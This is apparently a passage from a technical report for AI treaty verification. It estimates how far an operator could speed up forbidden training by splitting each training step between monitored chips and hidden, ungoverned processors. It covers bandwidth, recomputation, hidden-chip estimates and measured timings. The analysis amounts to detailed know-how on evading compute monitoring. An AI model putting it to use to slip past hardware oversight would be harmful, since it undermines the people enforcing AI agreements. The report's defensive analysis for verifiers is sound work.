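- Repeating the scoring and averaging once adds 4sh per token, which is 4Bs²h for a batch of B sequences.
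- The ratio is therefore 1 + 4sh/(72h² + 12sh), which simplifies to 1 + s/(18h + 3s).

The printed total for hardware FLOPs adds 12sh instead of 4sh, as if the repeated operations also needed a second backward pass. This must be an error, because for sequences longer than 3h it would make rerunning part of attention more expensive than rerunning the entire layer. The correct form is 1 + s/(18h + 3s), which gives an overhead of 0.9 percent for GPT-3 and 0.5 percent for MT-NLG. These lower overheads strengthen the paper's case for selective recomputation. The correction also slightly lowers the HFU figures. For the GPT-3-sized model, the paper reports an MFU of 51.4 percent and an HFU of 52.8 percent, and the corrected HFU is about 51.9 percent.

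The overhead grows with sequence length. For a model with a width of 8,192, it is 4.8 percent at 8,192 tokens and 19 percent at 65,536, and it approaches a third as attention comes to dominate the step. FlashAttention has about half this overhead. It also recomputes the attention weights during the backward pass, but it keeps the result of the averaging, so only the scoring has to run again. *Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) calls the added running time negligible because the recomputed values stay in the chip's fast cache.

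Developers now choose which individual operations to recompute. The Megatron Core guide reports that recomputing normalization, nonlinear functions and one projection within attention saves 42.4 GB of memory per GPU for DeepSeek-V3, and that such fine-grained recomputation adds less than 5 percent to the compute. In a mixture-of-experts model, full recomputation also has to repeat the exchange of tokens between chips, because it reruns the experts.

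Some developers still use full recomputation for very long sequences. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, describes selective recomputation throughout pretraining and in later tuning on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, it reports full recomputation of every layer. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes full recomputation for packed video and sensor sequences of about 1.5 million tokens. A verifier therefore can't assume one ratio for all of a developer's runs, or even for all stages of training one model.

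Some recent work accepts inexact gradients to reduce the compute that recomputation takes. In Ahmed and Oyallon's method, the program records during the forward pass which parts of each layer contribute most to its output. It later reruns only those parts and computes gradients only through them. When Ahmed and Oyallon kept two thirds of the feed-forward network, those layers took no more compute than in ordinary training without recomputation. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 1.7 percent. Keeping one third cut the layers' total compute to about two thirds of the ordinary amount and raised perplexity by 3.6 percent.

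With one third kept, the rerun and the gradients together take as many operations as the forward pass, instead of the usual twice as many. That would weaken any argument that relies on gradients taking a lot of compute. But these results come from a model with 488 million parameters, and the largest model Ahmed and Oyallon tried had 953 million. It is unknown whether a frontier developer would accept the loss in quality.

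### When gradients are computed on another machine

If ungoverned processors compute the gradients, the activations have to reach them over a network. In a model of about 70 billion parameters, with a width of 8,192 and 80 GPT-style layers, the activations take up 34 × 8,192 × 80 bytes, or about 22 MB per token, leaving out the attention term. The layer inputs alone take up 2 × 8,192 × 80 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token. With a batch of 4 million tokens, the network would have to carry 89 TB at every training step for the full activations, or 5.2 TB for the layer inputs alone.

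Sending the larger amount would strain even a good data center network. In the cluster that Korthikanti and colleagues used, each A100 had a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 25 GB per second of network bandwidth. At peak speed, a chip would run the forward pass on about 2,200 tokens per second and produce about 50 GB of activations per second, twice what its network connection could carry. Sending only the layer inputs would take about 3 GB per second.

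Some of the reduction takes almost no extra compute. The receiving processors could redo the normalization steps and nonlinear functions and regenerate the dropout masks from a shared random seed. That leaves the two normalization inputs, the queries, keys and values, the input to the output projection, and the input to the nonlinear function. Together they take 20h bytes per layer, or about 13 MB per token for this model. Reducing this much further would mean repeating matrix multiplications, which account for nearly all of the forward pass's compute.

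| What crosses the network | Data per token | Gradient processors' work per token |
|---|---|---|
| All activations except attention weights | 22 MB | About 4N FLOP |
| Only what would take large multiplications to rebuild | 13 MB | About 4N FLOP |
| Layer inputs only | 1.3 MB | About 6N FLOP |

All of these figures could be reduced. They assume 2-byte numbers, and storing activations in 8 bits could shrink them. However, the Megatron Core guide estimates that 8-bit training would save only about 12 percent of DeepSeek-V3's activation memory, because most of the values don't qualify for 8-bit storage. Sending only every second layer's input would also halve the 1.3 MB without another rerun. A verifier who set a bandwidth limit just below one of these figures would be relying on the operator not to switch to a program that needs less bandwidth.

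Inside a single server, moving activations is often better than recomputing them. The Megatron Core guide reports that moving some activations to CPU memory and back reduced GPU memory use by 10 to 18 percent and slowed training by only 1.6 to 2 percent. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026), which describes training on more than 10,000 GPUs, finds that moving activations usually suits operations limited by arithmetic, such as large matrix multiplications, while recomputation suits those limited by memory access, such as normalization. A network between separate facilities would normally be much slower than the connections inside a server, which makes recomputation more favorable even for large matrix multiplications.

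That choice reduces the traffic by a factor of 17, but the ungoverned processors then have to repeat the forward pass that the governed accelerators have already run. This raises the ungoverned processors' work from 4N to 6N FLOP per token, as much as an entire ordinary training step, and reduces whatever the operator gained by splitting the step.

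## How much forward passes on governed chips can add

If governed accelerators run all the forward passes, the ungoverned processors must still do 4N of the 6N FLOP that each training token requires. They can therefore train at most 1.5 times as fast as they could alone, however many governed accelerators the operator has. Activation recomputation can lower this limit to 1.0 or raise it to 2.0, and freezing most of the model's weights also raises it.

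### The throughput model

Let G be the usable speed of the governed accelerators and U that of the ungoverned processors, both in FLOP/s. Usable speed means a chip's peak speed times the fraction of the peak it reaches in practice. Let r be the fraction of the forward pass that the ungoverned processors repeat because they didn't receive the activations. Each token then takes 2N FLOP on the governed side and (4 + 2r)N on the ungoverned side. Every token has to pass through both, so the slower side sets the pace:

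tokens per second = the smaller of G/(2N) and U/((4 + 2r)N)

Working alone, the ungoverned processors would handle U/((6 + 2q)N) tokens per second, where q is the fraction of the forward pass they would repeat anyway to save memory. If governed accelerators are plentiful, the second term in the formula is the smaller one, and dividing it by the baseline gives

gain limit = (6 + 2q)/(4 + 2r)

N and U both cancel, so the limit is the same for a small model on ten gaming cards and a large one on 10,000 undeclared accelerators. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part used to take. The forward pass is a third of the work in an ordinary training step, so removing it leaves two thirds.

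Suppose the ungoverned processors have a usable speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about what 2,500 H100s deliver at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Without recomputation, they would need 73 days to complete the run with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens on their own. If governed accelerators ran the forward passes at 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the run would take 49 days. With 200 times as much governed capacity, it would still take 49 days.

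With less governed capacity than that, the ungoverned processors would have spare time, which they could use for complete training steps on other tokens. With 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s of governed capacity, for example, the run would take 58 days.

### Four cases of recomputation

| Repeated when working alone | Repeated when the step is split | Ungoverned FLOP per token, alone | Ungoverned FLOP per token, split | Gain limit |
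|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 6N | 4N | 1.5 |
| Whole forward pass | Whole forward pass | 8N | 6N | 1.33 |
| Nothing | Whole forward pass | 6N | 6N | 1.0 |
| Whole forward pass | Nothing | 8N | 4N | 2.0 |

The limit of 1.5 applies when the ungoverned processors have enough memory to train without recomputation and receive every activation they need. If they would repeat the forward pass whether or not governed chips ran it first, the saving of 2N is a smaller share of their total compute, and the limit falls to 1.33.

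When r is 1.0, the operator gains nothing, because the ungoverned processors receive only the layer inputs and do a complete training step themselves. If they skipped the last matrix multiplication in each GPT-style layer, r would fall to two thirds and the limit would rise to 1.13.

Reaching the limit of 2.0 requires ungoverned processors with so little memory that, working alone, they would have to repeat the whole forward pass. Because they couldn't store all the activations in advance, they would also need network connections fast enough to receive each layer's activations just before using them. This combination is uncommon because processors with little memory, such as gaming cards, usually have slow connections too.

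An operator with good ungoverned hardware would have a q close to zero. Korthikanti and colleagues cut the running time added by recomputation by more than 90 percent. They did this by recomputing selectively and by dividing among several chips some activations that each chip had previously stored in full. In a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, this raised model FLOPs utilization from 42.1 to 54.2 percent, so training ran 29 percent faster. The remaining recomputation barely affects the gain limit. For a model like GPT-3, it repeats about 2.7 percent of the forward pass, which gives a limit of 1.51 if the split step repeats nothing.

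These methods work best among chips with very fast links, such as those inside one server, so scattered, weaker processors might still need full recomputation. But for most operators a verifier would worry about, the realistic maximum is 1.5, or close to 1.0 if the network can carry only the layer inputs.

### Frozen weights

Without recomputation, the gain limit for any kind of gradient training is 1 plus the ratio of forward to backward compute. With LoRA, which freezes nearly all the weights, the two passes take about the same compute, so the limit is about 2.0. The thin trainable matrices lower it slightly, to 1.996 for a width of 8,192 and a rank of 16. Training a quarter of the weights, spread evenly through the layers, gives a limit of 1.8.

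Very long sequences lower the limit for frozen models because attention has a larger backward pass. The limit falls to 1.67 when sequences are six times as long as the model is wide.

Training only the last few layers raises the gain limit much further. If only the top eight layers of an 80-layer model are trained, the backward pass takes about a fifth as much compute as the forward pass, and the limit is about 6. But this applies to light adjustment of an already trained model, which takes little compute in total.

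The difference could still matter if an agreement restricts that later stage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. One would forbid post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10²³ FLOP and begin monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Running at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 16 H100s would need about 181 days to reach 10²³ FLOP. With LoRA, and with governed chips supplying the forward passes, the same run would take about 90 days. The agreement's drafters could cancel this twofold gain by halving the number of chips an operator may run without monitoring.

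### How much governed capacity the operator can use

The two sides are in balance when G/(2N) equals U/((4 + 2r)N), so U is (2 + r) times G. The ungoverned processors then hold (2 + r)/(3 + r) of the total capacity, which is two thirds if they repeat none of the forward pass and three quarters if they repeat all of it. Below that share, some governed accelerators have no forward passes to run for the forbidden training.

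Above the balance point, the operator runs short of governed accelerators and gains less than the limit. If 80 percent of the capacity were ungoverned, the governed 20 percent could raise training speed by at most a quarter. But if an agreement missed 80 percent of the relevant hardware, that gap would be a more urgent problem for the verifier than split training steps.

### How much compute might be ungoverned

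There is no direct measurement of the share that a future agreement would miss. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published an estimate for Plan A, its scenario in which the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centers that each side can audit. The optimistic end of its 80 percent confidence interval leaves 0.1 percent of the world's AI compute unmonitored. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the project, gives the group's less optimistic estimate that governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent untracked.

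The share would shrink over time if all new chips went to monitored sites. One branch of the scenario has a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world of roughly 200 million at the start of 2029, or 0.25 percent. (An H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches one H100's speed.)

Ownership data support a rough estimate that a first attempt at monitoring would miss 5 percent of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite records linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns a chip isn't enough to locate it. Public research has located data centers housing only about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

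Their figures also suggest why 0.1 percent is ambitious. Satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. Two 10-megawatt facilities would hold about 0.1 percent of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Estimates of smuggling are the best evidence of how many chips have already escaped legal controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of the compute smuggled into China through 2025. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents named in indictments and news investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about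 3 percent of the world total, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI compute. China could declare them under a treaty, but if it hid them and declared everything else, that third would be ungoverned. Running forward passes on governed chips could then raise China's forbidden training capacity from about 33 percent of its total compute to 50 percent, using only a quarter of its declared chips.

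All of these estimates concern AI accelerators. CPUs and gaming cards would add to the ungoverned total, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out.

### Three worked examples

Suppose the world's usable AI compute is 100 units and all of it is available to one operator. Neither arrangement uses recomputation, and the network is fast enough to carry every activation:

| Ungoverned share | Training capacity alone | With governed forward passes | Governed units used | Governed units that add nothing |
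|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 99.85 |
| 5% | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 25 | 25 |

The governed accelerators contribute half as much as the ungoverned processors in every row. At an ungoverned share of 5 percent, the governed accelerators add 2.5 units out of a possible 95, as if monitoring had made them 38 times slower at forbidden training. The equivalent slowdown is about 2,000 times at a share of 0.1 percent but only twofold at 50 percent. A verifier who finds more of the ungoverned processors therefore reduces both what those processors can do and what the governed accelerators can add.

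Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. 0.1 percent of the 20 million is 20,000, and 5 percent is 1 million. Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would forbid training above 10²⁷ FLOP. 20,000 H100s would take about 4 years to reach that limit alone, or 2.6 years if governed chips ran the forward passes. One million would take 29 days alone, or 19 days with the same help. These figures assume that each H100 runs at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and they ignore the difficulty of making scattered chips work together.

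If a million chips are hidden, the agreement has failed whether or not the operator splits the training step. If only 20,000 are hidden, saving 16 months could matter. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to train an AI that could set off an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress. If computing speed were the only constraint, a 1.5-fold speedup would cut ten years to less than seven. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the project would also need ideas and skilled people.

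The gain is small compared with the other uncertainties a verifier faces. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled compute is 5.5 times the lower end. Algorithmic progress also matters more, because at the rates Barnett cites, 3- to 60-fold a year, better algorithms would deliver the equivalent of a 1.5-fold gain in one to four and a half months.

### Moving the data

The model assumes that activations reach the ungoverned processors instantly. To account for limited network bandwidth, let B be the number of bytes per second that can leave the governed side and a the number of bytes each token requires. Training can't exceed B/a tokens per second, whatever the values of G and U.

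An ungoverned cluster equal to 10,000 H100s, again at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, would have to process 14.3 million tokens per second to gain the full 1.5 times on the 70-billion-parameter model. Even if it recomputed every activation that takes little arithmetic to recompute, it would need to receive about 13 MB of activations per token. That is about 187 TB per second, enough to fill some 3,700 network links of 400 gigabits per second. Sending only the layer inputs would reduce the traffic to between 12 and 14 TB per second, but it would also lower the maximum gain to between 1.0 and 1.13 times.

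| What the governed accelerators send | Traffic for the 10,000-H100 cluster | Gain limit |
|---|---|---|
| All activations except attention weights | 318 TB per second | 1.5 |
| Only what would take large multiplications to rebuild | 187 TB per second | 1.5 |
| Layer inputs only | 12 to 14 TB per second | 1.0 to 1.13 |

Traffic on this scale is conceivable inside a data center built for it, but very hard to arrange between separate sites. The problem is less severe for larger models, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the activations in each layer but quadruples the arithmetic, which halves the traffic per FLOP.

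A verifier can also deliberately cap network bandwidth with "interconnect limits", as in the pods of chips that Scher and Thiergart describe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI accelerators in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference. It also mentions a prototype by the company Amodo that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays. The method needs only metadata about the traffic, so inspectors wouldn't have to read what the chips send.

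Such limits are meant to stop accelerators from exchanging gradients, but they would also block activations. Suppose a rack of accelerators could send 10 MB per second, which is a lot of text. At 13 MB per token, the rack could supply activations for less than one token per second, whereas a single A100 can run the forward pass on about 2,200 tokens per second at peak speed. The 15-trillion-token run would take more than 600,000 rack-years. Even if the operator compressed the activations severalfold, it would have thousands of times too little bandwidth.

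### Waiting and synchronization

The backward pass on a batch can't start until some of the forward pass has finished. If the ungoverned processors were idle during every forward pass, the gain without recomputation would be 6/(4 + 2U/G). It would still be 1.50 with an ungoverned share of 0.1 percent and 1.46 with a share of 5 percent, because the much larger governed side would finish the forward pass almost at once. At 50 percent it would be exactly 1.0. An operator could avoid most of the waiting by dividing each batch into smaller pieces and running the backward pass on one piece during the forward pass on the next.

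Weight updates add a delay between batches. The governed accelerators need the new weights after every update, and the 70-billion-parameter model's weights take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each. In the example of 10,000 H100s, a batch of 4 million tokens would take about 0.28 seconds, so the weights would have to arrive at 500 GB per second. This is much less than the activation traffic, but it flows in the other direction and must reach every governed copy of the model.

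The operator could let the governed accelerators continue with slightly old weights. The gradients would then be for an earlier version of the model, and training might need more tokens to reach the same quality. A gain of 1.5 would fall to 1.36 if training needed 10 percent more tokens, and would disappear if it needed 50 percent more. The gain would also disappear if the ungoverned processors spent a third of their time waiting for data, assuming they never waited when they worked alone.

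### Slow processors and partial offloading

Running the forward passes on governed accelerators saves slow ungoverned processors a third of their time, just as it does fast ones, if they run the forward and backward passes at the same fraction of their peak speed. A slow processor takes longer over both passes, so the forward pass's share of its time is the same. A group of CPUs with a hundredth of the speed of an undeclared cluster would become 1.5 times as fast, but would still have only 1.5 percent of the cluster's original speed.

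The gain limit rises to 3 if the governed accelerators compute the input gradients as well as the forward pass. The ungoverned processors then compute only the weight gradients, so their work falls from 6N to 2N FLOP per token. The traffic would be large in this arrangement too. For every matrix, the ungoverned processors need the layer's input and the gradient at its output. Across all matrices in the 70-billion-parameter model, these total about 21 MB per token.

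However, the governed accelerators would then do half of the backward pass. They would need the loss and would have to carry gradients back through every layer, which inference never requires. The limit of 1.5 holds only while the governed accelerators run nothing but forward passes, so a verifier who relies on it must also be able to tell when they are computing gradients.

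## What measurements of real training steps show

The gain limit of 1.5 depends on two assumptions: that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, and that a chip runs both passes at the same fraction of its peak speed. Measurements support the first assumption, but the second is less reliable. In two sets of timings on Nvidia A100s, the backward pass took only 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as the forward pass, while on a phone it initially took up to 4.4 times as long.

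### Counting operations

The early work on the ratio used image-classification networks, not language models. Hobbhahn ran 13 standard networks on a Tesla P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016. Several tools gave nearly the same operation count for the forward pass. Counting operations in the backward pass required an Nvidia profiler, a program that records the operations a chip executes. The profiler missed some operations in a network called AlexNet and counted a single operation 16 times in another, VGG13.

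Hobbhahn could delete the duplicate entries but couldn't restore the missing ones. In the corrected data, most networks had a backward-to-forward ratio close to 2 to 1. The main exceptions were MobileNet and EfficientNet, probably because the profiler miscounted an unusual type of layer they contain. Individual layer types matched the theory well. Linear layers and convolutions (which apply the same few weights at every position in an image) took twice as many operations backward as forward. Dropout and pooling had a ratio of 1 to 1 but contributed little arithmetic.

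Epoch AI then built small networks to produce the exceptions. One of them has a single input number, so nearly all of its arithmetic takes place after the first layer. Its ratio reached the predicted 3 to 1 with very small batches and fell toward 2 to 1 with larger ones. The layer sizes in the published code imply a ratio of 2.99 with one example per batch and 2.01 with 64. Another network has nearly all its weights in the first layer, and its ratio approached 1 to 1 as the batch grew. In a small convolutional network, batch size made no visible difference, because each weight is used so many times per image that updating it adds little to the total arithmetic. A convolutional network with few layers had a ratio well below 2 to 1, which rose toward 2 to 1 as the researchers added layers.

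In a more recent study, *Chopper*, Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, on current hardware, eight AMD MI300X accelerators. They used the chips' built-in counters to compare the operations executed in each matrix multiplication with the number required in theory. The chips rarely executed extra operations. The only visible excess came from padding a matrix to a convenient size, in one forward multiplication at the smallest batch. Counting FLOP from a model's dimensions therefore seems safe for ordinary training, as long as the count includes any recomputation.

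### Forward and backward times

The backward pass's share of time is harder to predict than its share of FLOP. Korthikanti and colleagues timed a single transformer layer from a 22-billion-parameter model on eight A100s. The forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass 11.9, a ratio of 1.55. With four sequences of 2,048 tokens in the batch, the forward pass required about 7.8 × 10¹² FLOP and the backward pass about twice that. The chips therefore reached about 41 percent of their peak speed in the forward pass and 53 percent in the backward pass.

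Communication explains at least part of the difference. Chips that share a layer have to combine their partial results before they can continue. They wait for this exchange in the forward pass, but in the backward pass they can compute weight gradients while it runs.

Qi and colleagues found similar ratios in larger tests. They timed the forward pass, the input gradients and the weight gradients separately because their scheduling method needed the actual durations. Across models with 1.5 to 28.3 billion parameters, on up to 32 A100s, computing both kinds of gradient took about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as the forward pass.

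These timings slightly weaken the verifier's position. If the backward pass took 1.55 times as long as the forward pass on an operator's ungoverned chips, handing off the forward passes would save 39 percent of those chips' time instead of a third, and the gain limit would be 1.65 instead of 1.5.

Two other effects can change the ratio on data center chips. Kurzynski and colleagues found that delays in starting each operation took up a larger share of the forward pass than of the backward pass, which lowers the ratio, mostly with small batches and short sequences. Attention can raise the ratio, because FlashAttention uses two large matrix multiplications in the forward pass and five in the backward pass, with four for gradients and one to recompute the scores. *SlimPack* (2025), which presents a method for distributing sequences of different lengths among chips, treats FlashAttention as about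 2.5 times as much work backward as forward, and other matrix multiplications as about twice as much. It uses these ratios to show that chips with equal forward work can have unequal backward work.

A program's inefficiency can affect its running time more than the number of operations does. On the MI300X, FlashAttention's backward pass took longer with one sequence per batch than with two, although it had half as many operations to do. Kurzynski and colleagues concluded that nobody had properly optimized the program for batches of one. Chips also lower their clock speed to stay within their power limits, and this was the largest cause of the gap between theoretical and actual running time. Switching to a newer version of the software that divides a model among the chips raised the average clock speed by at least 20 percent, with almost no change in power.

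### The two halves of the backward pass

Computing the input gradients of a language model takes almost as many operations as computing the weight gradients, but not necessarily the same amount of time. In *2BP*, Rae, Lee and Richings (2024) wrote separate programs for the two computations and tested them on four networks: a 7-billion-parameter transformer, the older language model BERT-Large, the image network ResNet-152, and Mamba, a language model that doesn't use standard attention. They ran most of the tests on four A100s.

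The two halves of the backward pass, input gradients and weight gradients, usually took unequal time, and the split depended heavily on the type of network. For example, attention's scoring and averaging steps add time only to the input gradients. Batch normalization, which rescales activations in image networks, needs much less work for its weight gradients than for its input gradients.

Like Qi and colleagues, Rae and colleagues postponed the weight gradients to fill idle time, which raised throughput by a factor of 1.10 to 1.70. Their formula, which assumes that the forward pass and the two halves of the backward pass all take the same time, predicts 1.4 in the case where they measured 1.70. Either the real times were far from equal, or combining the postponed weight gradients into larger multiplications made them run faster. The method also needed more memory, from 1.02 times as much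 for one transformer schedule to 2.67 times as much for Mamba.

If governed chips computed the input gradients as well as the forward pass, the gain would therefore probably vary more between types of network than the operation counts imply.

### How software changes the ratio

The largest departure from the counts is in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026), which describes adapting a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro using LoRA and full recomputation. With this setup, the backward pass mainly repeats the forward pass and computes the input gradients, so it should have taken about twice as long as the forward pass. It took 3.4 to 4.4 times as long.

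The extra time came from how the phone stored the model's weights. To save memory, the program kept them as 4-bit numbers in groups of 64, arranged in the order inference reads them. Computing input gradients requires reading the same weights in the other direction, and Apple's machine-learning software, MLX, did this with a slow general-purpose routine. MLX also contained a fast routine, but it had two bugs and no part of the software called it. After Geyko and colleagues fixed the fast routine and put it into use, the backward pass took 1.8 to 2.2 times as long as the forward pass, close to the predicted ratio.

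The same study also examined ten other programs for running models and found that nine had no fast routine for this calculation. An operator using such software on phones or similar devices would spend an unusually large share of the time on gradients, so governed forward passes would help less. In Apple's software, the input gradients alone once took about 3.5 times as long as the forward pass. Without recomputation, that would cut LoRA's gain limit from about 2 to about 1.3. A verifier shouldn't rely on gradients being this slow, however, because one research team fixed the problem and Apple's software now includes the fix.

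The phone experiments also tested whether freezing the lower layers shortens training as the counts predict. Training adapters in only the last 18 of 36 layers should reduce the work to 67 percent of that needed to train adapters in every layer, because the first 18 layers then need neither gradients nor recomputation. The measured time fell to between 57 and 60 percent. Overheating didn't explain the ratio between the passes, because every part of the training step slowed by nearly the same proportion when the phone slowed down.

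Backward routines for newer types of model are still improving quickly. *ReWY* (2026) presents new routines for delta-rule attention, which updates a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. They reduce seven matrix multiplications to three and made the attention backward pass 1.2 to 1.7 times faster on H100s and H200s. A ratio measured with last year's software may therefore be out of date, even for the same chip and model.

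| Test | Recomputation | Ratio predicted from operations | Measured ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korthikanti and colleagues, one layer on eight A100s | None | 2 | 1.55 |
| Korthikanti and colleagues, the same layer | Full | 3 | 2.53 |
| Qi and colleagues, whole models on up to 32 A100s | None | 2 | About 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Geyko and colleagues, LoRA on a phone before the repair | Full | 2 | 3.4 to 4.4 |
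| Geyko and colleagues, LoRA on a phone after the repair | Full | 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

### What recomputation costs in practice

Full recomputation takes about as long as the forward pass it repeats. In the layer from the 22-billion-parameter model, it lengthened the backward pass by 7.6 milliseconds, from 11.9 to 19.5, and the original forward pass took 7.7. The whole step took 39 percent longer, rather than the 33 percent expected from operation counts, because the ordinary backward pass was faster than expected from its count. For models with 530 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the overhead was 36 percent. On the iPhone, repeating the forward pass took 0.7 to 0.9 times as long as running it the first time.

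Selective recomputation adds little time, but more than you would expect from its operation count. When Korthikanti and colleagues repeated only the attention scores and averages, the step took 1.3 milliseconds longer. These operations make up about 5 percent of the layer's forward FLOP, but repeating them took 17 percent as long as the whole forward pass, probably because they move a lot of data through memory for each calculation. Combining selective recomputation with their method of sharing activations between chips reduced the overhead to 4 percent for this layer and 2 percent for the two largest models.

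The savings were similar over complete training steps. For the GPT-3-sized model, a step on 64 A100s took 18.13 seconds with full recomputation and 13.75 seconds with the improved methods. For the trillion-parameter model on 512 A100s, the step time fell from 94.42 to 71.49 seconds.

The best activations to recompute depend on sequence length. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes multimodal models that process batches of about 74,000 tokens. At that length, attention takes a lot of computation to repeat but its output is small, so NVIDIA kept the attention outputs and recomputed other activations. NVIDIA estimates that full recomputation adds roughly 33 percent more FLOP per step, and reports that keeping the attention outputs raised throughput by 13 percent for the smaller Cosmos3-Nano. If running time were proportional to FLOP, this would have removed a little under half of the overhead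 of full recomputation.

Training Cosmos 3 also involved a large amount of forward work that the usual ratio leaves out. A separate network compresses each video before it reaches the main model. That network's weights are frozen and nothing before it needs gradients, so it runs only forward. In the first version of the software, it took up most of the forward pass time for the smaller models. Nvidia later reduced this time considerably by processing more frames at once and compiling the program in advance. A verifier who estimates the forward work of such a model as 2N FLOP per token will undercount it if N counts only the weights being trained.

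### Dividing training between a GPU and a CPU

Engineers already openly split training between different kinds of processors, usually to save memory. With a common form of the Adam optimizer, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer's state. An H100 with 96 GB of memory could therefore hold only about 6 billion parameters, before counting activations. The CPUs in the same machine usually have much more memory.

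*ZeRO-Offload* (2021) moves the gradients, the optimizer's records and the weight update to the CPU, but leaves both the forward and backward passes on the GPU. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) describes a step of this method:

1. The CPU copies the latest weights to the GPU.
2. The GPU runs the forward pass and then the backward pass.
3. During the backward pass, the GPU sends gradients to the CPU's memory as they become available.
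4. After the backward pass, the CPU updates the weights.

The GPU runs the forward and backward passes and the CPU runs the update because their workloads grow differently. Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) point out in *SuperOffload* that the work in both passes is proportional to the number of parameters times the batch size, while the update depends only on the number of parameters. A larger batch therefore adds work for the GPU but not for the CPU. If the CPU also had to compute gradients, its work would grow with the batch too, and the GPU would spend most of its time waiting.

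This division also needs far less communication than separating the forward and backward passes. At each step, ZeRO-Offload sends 2 bytes of gradient per parameter to the CPU and 2 bytes of updated weight back. For a 70-billion-parameter model, this comes to 280 GB per step, however many tokens are in the batch. Sending the activations for a batch of 4 million tokens would move 89 TB, about 300 times as much.

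Even so, the GPU and CPU often wait for each other. Training programs typically shrink unusually large gradients, and the CPU needs all the gradients before it can decide whether to do so. The GPU then waits for the updated weights before starting the next step. When Lian and colleagues ran ZeRO-Offload on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, the GPU was idle for 40 to 50 percent of each step. Their own system starts updating the weights before the check is complete and corrects the result if necessary. With other improvements, it was up to 2.5 times as fast as earlier offloading systems and could train a 25-billion-parameter model on a single GH200.

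Two systems from 2026 go further and keep the weights in CPU memory too. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026) sends weights to the GPU only when it needs them for a calculation. The later *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sends one layer's weights at a time to the GPU, runs the layer, and frees the memory for the next. During the backward pass, it sends the weights again, recomputes activations from stored checkpoints, and returns the gradients to the CPU for the Adam update. On one H200 with 1.5 TB of CPU memory, it trained models with up to 120 billion parameters. For a 14-billion-parameter model on a GH200, it was 1.84 times as fast as a widely used offloading system.

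The connection between CPU and GPU is the main constraint on this design, because each layer's weights have to arrive while the GPU is still working on the previous layer. Yuan and colleagues give a practical speed of about 26 GB per second for one common connection. In the time it takes to send a 2-byte weight at that speed, a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can apply the weight to about 38,000 tokens in the forward pass. Batches of at least that size can therefore hide the transfer time completely. Larger batches wouldn't help an operator who sent activations instead, because activation traffic grows with the number of tokens.

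None of these systems computes the main gradients on the CPU. This is good evidence that doing so is inefficient, but their designers could use the GPU for both passes. An operator whose governed GPUs could run only forward passes would have to compare the CPU with whatever other ungoverned hardware it had. The evidence also has little bearing on undeclared AI chips, which could run a backward pass well.

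### How slow CPUs are

For the GH200, Lian and colleagues list peak speeds of 3.0 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the CPU and 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the GPU, a 330-fold difference. The gap has grown quickly. The GPU was about 60 times faster than the CPU in the machine originally used for ZeRO-Offload, and about 136 times faster in a later machine with A100s.

At the GH200's peak speeds, a backward pass on the CPU would take 660 times as long as a forward pass on the GPU, because the backward pass has twice the operations and the CPU is 330 times slower. Training with this split would take 220 times as long as training on the GPU alone. It would be 1.5 times as fast as training on the CPU alone, which matches the gain limit.

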